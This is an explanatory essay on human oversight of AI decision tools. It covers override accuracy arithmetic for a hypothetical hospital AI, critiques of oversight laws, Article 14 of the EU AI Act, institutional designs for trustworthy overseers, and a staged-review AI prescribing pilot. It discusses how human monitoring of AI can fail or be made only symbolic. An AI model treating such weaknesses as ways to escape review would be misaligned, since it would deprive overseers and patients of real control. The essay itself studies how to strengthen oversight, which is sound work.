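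The study doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions than a working tool would have. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the tool would have produced with correct data, which doesn't mean it was wrong about the child, and most of the scores shown were close to the intended ones. The county never let the tool decide alone, yet *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes the study as showing that humans with the tool did better than the tool alone. The report's evidence is that a larger share of the investigated cases led to services for the family after the tool arrived. That suggests the tool helped the workers, but it doesn't show that the workers improved on the tool's decisions.

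A human who catches breakdowns can be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose BetterTogether's doctor overrides DocBot in half of the cases where she alone is right and in 30% of those where DocBot alone is right. Per 1,000 patients, she corrects 40 mistakes and adds 54, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.6%. Her patients are still better off if the mistakes she corrects would have done twice as much harm on average as those she adds. She might, for example, reliably stop lethal doses but wrongly override DocBot on mild rashes.

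### What can review offer besides accuracy?

Patients may also want a doctor for reasons other than accuracy, such as being able to object or hearing bad news from a person. A doctor who explains the plan and listens benefits them, even if her changes make DocBot's plans slightly worse. In-Mind argues that the AI Act neglects benefits like these, including transparency and the ability to contest decisions, and concentrates on reducing risk, where the evidence for human oversight is limited.

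These benefits can justify some loss of accuracy. With the figures above, 14 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer if a doctor had the final say. Some patients would accept that, particularly for minor illnesses. The hospital should at least tell patients about the extra errors, since many probably want a doctor to have the final say because they think it makes mistakes less likely.

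BetterTogether may not have to choose, because a doctor can examine patients, explain plans and pass on objections without being free to replace DocBot's answer whenever she disagrees. She could stop a plan that looks dangerous and send other disagreements to a colleague. But patients might find her less reassuring if they knew her powers were limited, because people care whether the human has real influence.

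### Can oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that governments have relied on human oversight without much evidence that it works. Some of the documents restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the machine, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

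Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. London police officers believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score, so officials with full authority and plenty of confidence can still make a system less fair.

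Green also argues that an oversight rule helps a bad algorithm survive if it makes the public and politicians feel safe without fixing the algorithm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but still let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is circular, because the score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and then the court's worries about errors and bias are as serious as before.

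Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green adds that even a perfect overseer wouldn't help if using the algorithm is itself unjust, and that having one might make it harder to argue for a ban.

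The claim that people are bad at oversight fits the experiments in which the AI is better than the human. It seems too broad for tasks where people are better, and for breakdowns like the one in Allegheny County. The claim that oversight rules keep bad algorithms in use is plausible, given how much a human's presence can raise acceptance of automated decisions. But Green supports it with individual cases, and we can't tell from them how many of these algorithms governments would have abandoned without the rules.

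Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to write a report that justifies using the algorithm and gives evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the report, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would rely mostly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

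### What does Article 14 of the AI Act require?

Article 14 obliges developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
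- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to pick overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also covers systems that only give recommendations, unlike the GDPR's rule on decisions that a machine makes alone.

The list gives overseers the means to act but doesn't require anyone to show that they improve decisions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, noted that the draft law required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The European Parliament had proposed that humans should not interfere if this would increase risks or harm the system's performance. The final Act leaves out this exception, which would have applied to many of BetterTogether's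 overrides.

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date would probably apply to DocBot. A European patient who feels safer today because the AI Act requires effective oversight is relying on a duty that doesn't apply yet.

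### Designing oversight for fallible people

Laux agrees with Green that the solution lies in institutions, but focuses more on making the overseers trustworthy. Democracies earn trust partly through institutions built on distrust of the people in power, such as elections and independent courts. Laux wants to apply the same distrust to AI overseers, and proposes six principles: justification, limited terms, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, legal accountability, and transparency.

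The principles cover people who can influence a decision before it takes effect, like the doctor who reviews DocBot's plans, and people who check or correct decisions afterwards, like an auditor. Both groups may lack the skill to find mistakes or have a reason not to look for them. An auditor who hopes for repeat business may be lenient with a developer, so Laux suggests rotating auditors, although new auditors know less about the system.

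Requiring two doctors to agree on each override could make decisions at BetterTogether more accurate. Suppose one doctor working alone would correct 60% of the DocBot mistakes that she can recognise, but also override 30% of the cases where only DocBot is right. Accuracy would be 89.4%, slightly worse than DocBot's. Now suppose a second doctor must approve every override, and approves 60% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Then $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.36, $q$ falls from 0.3 to 0.09, and accuracy rises to 91.3%. This is better than DocBot alone because the second doctor blocks far more bad overrides than good ones.

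Having a second doctor works only if that doctor really thinks about the case. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring example, they found that having two official overseers created a risk that neither would feel responsible. A hospital could reduce this risk by not telling the second doctor what the first one thinks.

Laux also has a reservation about Green's written justifications. An agency can count deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a report may make an algorithm's fairness look more certain than it is. Public approval of such a report could then give the algorithm the same undeserved legitimacy that Green fears from human oversight.

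Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight, which make it easier to say what BetterTogether is promising. The least demanding is handover, where a human takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, where the human spots and deals with individual bad outputs. The most demanding is synergy, where the human and the AI together do better than either alone. A hospital that can manage only handover shouldn't let patients think that its doctors improve every plan.

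All three depend on the doctor having enough understanding and control to be more than a symbol. She may lose some of that understanding if DocBot does most of the diagnosing, so a review that works in its first year could be much weaker ten years later.

Hospitals could check this by occasionally giving doctors plans with known mistakes, mixed in with plans that experts have confirmed, and counting how often the doctors override each kind. Patients would learn far more from the resulting estimates of $p$ and $q$ than from the words "human oversight". The test plans should never reach a real patient.

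### A review that shrinks in stages

If the AI performs well, it may make sense to reduce human review over time. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

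Over the course of the pilot, the human thus goes from being able to prevent a mistake to mostly finding out about it later. This seems reasonable for acne creams, because a bad choice rarely does lasting harm. Having to approve thousands of nearly identical prescriptions would also probably make physicians less attentive.

100 patients are too few to rule out rare problems. If none of them has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% after 500 patients without one. And if the physician approves all of the first 100 prescriptions, the AI may be good or the physician may not be looking closely. Planting a few wrong prescriptions among the right ones would help show which.

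Patients also need to know which stage they are in. The 90th patient gets a prescription that a physician has approved, while the 600th may get one that no physician will ever see. If both have heard only that physicians oversee the AI, they may trust it equally. Each prescription could state whether a physician has checked it, so that patients can decide how much that matters.
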